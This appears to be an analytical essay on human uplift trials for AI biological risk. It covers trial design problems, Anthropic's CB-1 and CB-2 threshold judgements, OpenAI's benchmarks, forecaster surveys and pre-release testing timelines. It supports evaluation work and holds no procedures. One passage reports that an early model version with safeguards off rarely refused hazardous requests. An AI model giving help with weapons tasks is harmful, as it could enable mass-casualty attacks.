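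A company can update an AI model at any time without telling the researchers studying it, a problem with almost no equivalent in medicine, where a drug stays the same throughout a trial. One cybersecurity researcher said that a model began refusing more requests while the team was planning its study, and that the team had lost access to the earlier version. The researcher said "you're comparing apples and oranges" when a study runs for three months.

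If a model is updated during the study and everyone in the treatment arm gets the new version on the same day, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models. If some participants get the new version earlier than others, people in the same arm receive different treatments, and the researchers may not know who used which version.

By design, participants in the laboratory trial got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they did most of their work with older models. The result reflects the mix of models and can't be credited to any single one. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through their study and found that it had no significant effect on the results. But only 11% of participants used it, so this check could have missed a real improvement.

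The experts mainly recommend that developers keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study and label every version clearly. Researchers could use these versions in a secure setting if the developer didn't want to release them publicly. This would make results much easier to interpret, but it depends on developers' cooperation, and few people may still use the fixed version by the end of a long trial. Adding new models during a study keeps it current but makes its answer less definite.

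### Moving baselines and leaky settings

The alternatives to an AI system also change, so the control arm of a study in one year may have better tools than the treatment arm had a few years earlier. One expert described a "boiling frog" problem, the risk of overlooking a large rise because it comes in small steps. The experts suggest giving control arms standard sets of tools and stating clearly which earlier technology or way of working each result is measured against. Keeping one old reference point alongside the current one would show the total change.

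Users also become more skilled. One expert said that the same group of people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with language models. Researchers can screen participants for AI skill, train them, or adjust for skill in the analysis, but none of these methods predicts how well people will use a model several years after its release. Another expert complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it later, although safety decisions may depend more on the latter.

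To keep AI advice from reaching the control arm, the experts suggest recruiting from many places and scheduling the groups at different times. They also suggest an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing money. These precautions are easier in a short, closely supervised study, but researchers may learn less from a short study about how people use AI over weeks of ordinary work.

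Some proposed remedies are meant to make studies faster. A company that releases a product in stages could let researchers compare people who already have it with people who are still waiting, provided the order doesn't depend on skill or interest. One expert suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants to find faults in a study's design before recruiting anyone. This might expose unclear instructions or a task with an unintended shortcut. Using the agents to estimate a base rate would be risky, because simulated patients did much better than real people in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

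Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still accurate. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as companies released new models. They would also need new control participants in every period. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a gain from one year to the next came from a better model, more skilful users or better search tools.

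## From a measured effect to a claim about risk

People often conflate three claims based on a trial result: that this model helped these people with this task, that models of this kind have a given capability, and that harm has become more likely. Each claim in the table relies on its own assumptions and those in the rows above it.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| This model helped these people with this task | Chance, contamination and uneven dropout don't explain the difference between the arms |
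| Models of this kind can help people like these with work like this | The participants, task, working conditions and model versions are typical |
| Harm has become more likely | Some people want to cause harm, can get the model's help, were held back by this task, and can overcome the other obstacles |

The data give the least direct support to the claim about harm. Suppose half of a risk comes from people who already have the necessary skill and half from beginners. If AI doubles the beginners' success rate and changes nothing else, the total risk rises by half. If the beginners can't get the equipment, it may hardly rise at all. But if news of what AI can do also doubles the number of beginners who try, their expected successes rise fourfold. A trial measures success per person, so it can't detect a change in how many people try.

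Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In it, the company acknowledges that the step from measured uplift to real-world risk depends on tacit knowledge, practical constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials, all of which are hard to quantify.

### Doubling from 1% and doubling from 30%

Suppose two trials each find a risk ratio of 2, but AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2% in one and from 30% to 60% in the other. The middle rows of the table show what would happen if ten people outside the trials each made one attempt and succeeded at the same rates.

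| | From 1% to 2% | From 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra successes per 100 people | 1 | 30 |
| Expected successes among ten people | 0.1, rising to 0.2 | 3, rising to 6 |
| Chance that at least one of the ten succeeds | 9.6%, rising to 18.3% | 97.2%, rising to 99.99% |
| People needed per arm for 90% power | about 3,100 | about 56 |

For a useful skill such as ultrasound scanning, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% is far more valuable than a rise from 1% to 2%. The comparison is less simple if a single success would be a disaster. In ten attempts at a 30% success rate, at least one disaster is almost certain even without AI, so doubling the rate barely changes that chance, although it doubles the expected number of disasters. In ten attempts at 1%, doubling the rate nearly doubles the chance of a disaster, and an ordinary trial would almost certainly miss the increase.

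### Why a trial may understate or overstate capability

Righetti writes for METR that nobody yet knows whether trials underestimate or overestimate AI's effect on biology outside the study. He says they might underestimate it because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and because other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Newer models are another reason, as the 2026 retest of the cloning step suggests.

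Other features of that trial could have made AI look more capable than it would be in practice. Participants worked on simplified tasks in a ready-equipped laboratory, used models without the usual filters, and couldn't ask anyone online for help. A chatbot may add less for someone who can ask a knowledgeable person.

Supplying the equipment could bias the result in either direction. If equipment is the main obstacle outside the laboratory, an advantage in laboratory work may make little difference there. But if a model could also help people choose and set up equipment, the trial measured only part of the model's benefit.

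Splitting a procedure into separate tasks makes success more common, but it can hide how small gains multiply. If beginners pass each of three stages 20% of the time without AI and 30% with it, the risk ratio for each stage is 1.5. If the stages are also independent, 0.8% of beginners complete all three without AI and 2.7% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The gains multiply this way only if AI helps at every stage, and the cloning results in the laboratory trial are a reason to doubt that it does.

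### Anthropic's trials

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). As of July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

The Anthropic trial tested Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten contract workers had up to two days to write a plan for a hazardous task. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic compared Claude with the internet because the internet was the most easily accessible alternative.

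In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, and especially with Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the internet-only group. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and kept the previous ones, ASL-2, for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The company based this decision on a range of tests, not just the trial.

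In later trials, biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical points, and failing any one of them would make the whole procedure fail. The system card for Mythos Preview gives these averages:

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
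|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet. But none of them produced a complete protocol, and all but two of their protocols had at least four critical failures. Cutting the average number of critical failures from 6.6 to 4.3 leaves less for someone to fix, but a protocol with four still won't work. The model did about as well alone as the biologists did with it, so there is no sign that their training helped on this written task.

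The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which might explain the gap, but so might chance. With about ten people per group, a trial can easily rank two models in the wrong order.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. An average is a poor test for a rare but very serious harm, because one excellent protocol and 11 useless ones could be more dangerous than 12 modestly improved ones. Anthropic applied a more suitable rule in another trial, in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a hazardous task. A single plan would have been enough if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it and that it was credible to carry out, and could distinguish it from what earlier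 models had helped produce. No plan met this standard. Anthropic mentions no group without the model in that trial, so the result depends on graders' judgements of how much the model helped.

### Thresholds without numbers

Anthropic compares such results with two thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage.

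The policy's definition of CB-1 gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Mythos Preview had passed CB-1, but applied strong safeguards anyway. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it means the results of uplift trials have little effect on decisions about CB-1.

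The virology trial also doesn't match the CB-1 threshold because its participants had doctorates, while CB-1 concerns people with basic training. Anthropic reasons that a model can't reach CB-1 unless it can guide people as well as a typical expert. That reasoning justifies testing for expert-level guidance, but it doesn't show how well someone with an ordinary degree could follow it.

CB-2 originally also used the words "significantly help", but applied them to better-equipped groups, such as teams with expert support. In April, Anthropic conceded that many models already met a literal reading of this definition because they made such people generally more productive. It said it meant a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the policy. By June, the definition required a model to "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity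 is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy.

The new wording is clearer about what would count, but it still has no number. A company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it gives outsiders reason to be suspicious, even if the new version is better.

#### Teams of specialists and generalists

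Anthropic tested for this kind of substitution in June with Claude Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with someone skilled in using language models on a defensive research plan in plant biology. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called the exercise its strongest evidence from any single test that the model might be near CB-2.

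If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show that the model closed a gap. The generalists might have come close to the specialists on this task without it. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours the teams spent, but nobody tested this estimate.

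In September, five teams did the same task with Mythos 5.1. The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

Anthropic also had experts test the model on hazardous tasks and rate its "uplift" from 0 to 4. For Mythos 5.1, the median biology rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. These ratings are useful opinions from skilled users, but they don't measure uplift.

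#### From the tests to a release

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It added safeguards despite that decision. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has new filters that restrict advanced biology research, and the company offered the less restricted version only to vetted users.

The company has since reached the same decision about newer models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

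In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The public again gets a version with biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for the other (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's results from new research-planning exercises. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The June estimates averaged 72.5 days, but they were for a different task, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the newer model helps less.

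Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed CB-2, but asks what higher number would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. The question is fair because a feasibility score of 3 is much more reassuring if the threshold is 8 than if it is 4, and outsiders can't check the decision without knowing the threshold.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion. Its main criticism is that the decision depended heavily on subjective grading, possibly by fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also found no sign that any third party had checked the chemical and biological assessment, although outsiders had reviewed other risks. They recommend more experts and an independent assessor with access to the unpublished data.

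### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's published biology results are mainly about the model itself. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests for High biological capability from tests for Critical capability. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of the newer tests. In the first, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In the second, it tries to invent methods for computational biology. In the third, it tries to carry out laboratory work in a simulation. All three score the model working alone. The biology tests named in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for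 a life-science model released in October, are also mostly question sets and prediction tasks.

These tests leave out the user, so a High rating does not show that novices succeed more often with the model's help. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison lists no human trial for Google's models to accompany their test scores.

### What forecasters think a trial means for risk

Parry and colleagues tried to connect the laboratory trial to the risk of harm by asking for forecasts. Their 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most of the respondents had expected AI to help more than it did. Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases.

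The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or lower, and a quarter answered 1% or higher. The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately had a median answer of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters.

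The researchers then asked about hypothetical future trials with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a doubling. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

These medians roughly fit a formula in which the risk is a fixed 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of success in the AI group. The formula gives a risk of 0.3% when 5% succeed, 0.7% when 25% do and 1.2% when 50% do. On this interpretation, the forecasters attribute about two-thirds of the current risk to causes that have little to do with novices' laboratory skill. The formula is only a rough summary, because individual forecasts may differ widely from the medians.

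These figures are opinions about risk rather than measurements, because nobody has observed outbreaks at different levels of novice uplift. Most of these respondents had also just been wrong about a much narrower question. The range of answers narrowed noticeably in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

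The forecasts are still useful because they record in advance how people would interpret a result, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome one later. The respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Future trials can check those predictions, but not how likely success in a laboratory is to lead to an outbreak.

### Novices or experts

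Some people who work on biosecurity think studying novices is a mistake. Experts know what to ask and can recognise bad advice, so they should benefit from a more capable model sooner. If that is right, a company that waits for novice uplift as a warning will miss the point at which AI made experts more dangerous.

These critics also point out that past attackers were often not novices. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the deadly 2001 letter attacks to a senior government biodefence researcher. Someone with partial training may need help with only one or two problems.

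Anthropic's tests partly support the argument. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise benefited more from the model. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch mistakes, while others carried them forward. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that people may get this impression because they can't spot the model's errors outside their own field.

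The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber specialists. Suppose one adult in a million would try to cause mass harm, in a country with 200 million adults and 100,000 specialists. About 200 novices would try, but the expected number of specialists is only 0.1, which means roughly a one-in-ten chance that even one would try. If specialists succeed 20% of the time, their expected number of successes is 0.02. The novices would match this with a success rate of only one in 10,000.

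If AI doubled the specialists' success rate, it would add another 0.02 expected successes. If it raised the novices' rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, it would add 0.18. These results depend entirely on invented inputs, including the assumption that specialists are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause harm. But they show why the order in which groups benefit doesn't determine which group adds more risk. The novices' rate in the example is far too low for any realistic trial to measure.

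Novices are also easier to study, because researchers can recruit people with similarly little experience. A new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years in virology may both count as experts but perform very differently. One solution is to have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, in random order. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define in original research, and potentially dangerous work needs more oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting them now.

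A trial that included beginners, people with some training and experts could test whether experts benefit first. Until someone runs one, we can't use evidence about novices to rule out a danger from experts, or small studies of people with doctorates to show what novices would achieve.

### Trials that can't keep up with releases

Even a well-designed trial may finish too late to influence a release. Righetti says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. Participants in the laboratory trial spent eight weeks in the lab, and developers launched four new frontier models during the trial.

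Outside testers can have little time to assess a model before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation got access to the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access. That is less than half the length of the laboratory work in the 2025 trial. SecureBio had time to run benchmarks, which showed no distinct jump in biological capability. It also found that an early version with some safeguards turned off rarely refused one kind of hazardous request, and OpenAI supplied a version that did refuse.

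Righetti thinks running a full trial for every model is unrealistic. He proposes running trials twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers would keep using for each release in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. AI companies could share the cost of future trials, or government institutes could run them. Righetti says adding another model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. Measuring each model's effect separately would still require enough people using each one.

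The benchmarks also need room for scores to rise. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly approached the highest possible score on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. If every new model scores close to 100%, a trial can't show which scores correspond to more help for novices. Two trials a year would also give only a few data points, each with considerable uncertainty.

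Righetti's plan assumes that a company can respond after releasing a model. If the model runs on the company's own servers and a trial finds a problem, the company can tighten its safeguards. A few months of higher risk before then may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But the company can't tighten the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded. For models released that way, and for any model that could do intolerable harm before the next trial, the evidence has to come before the release. Safeguards take months to develop, so Righetti advises companies to build and test them before a trial shows they are needed.
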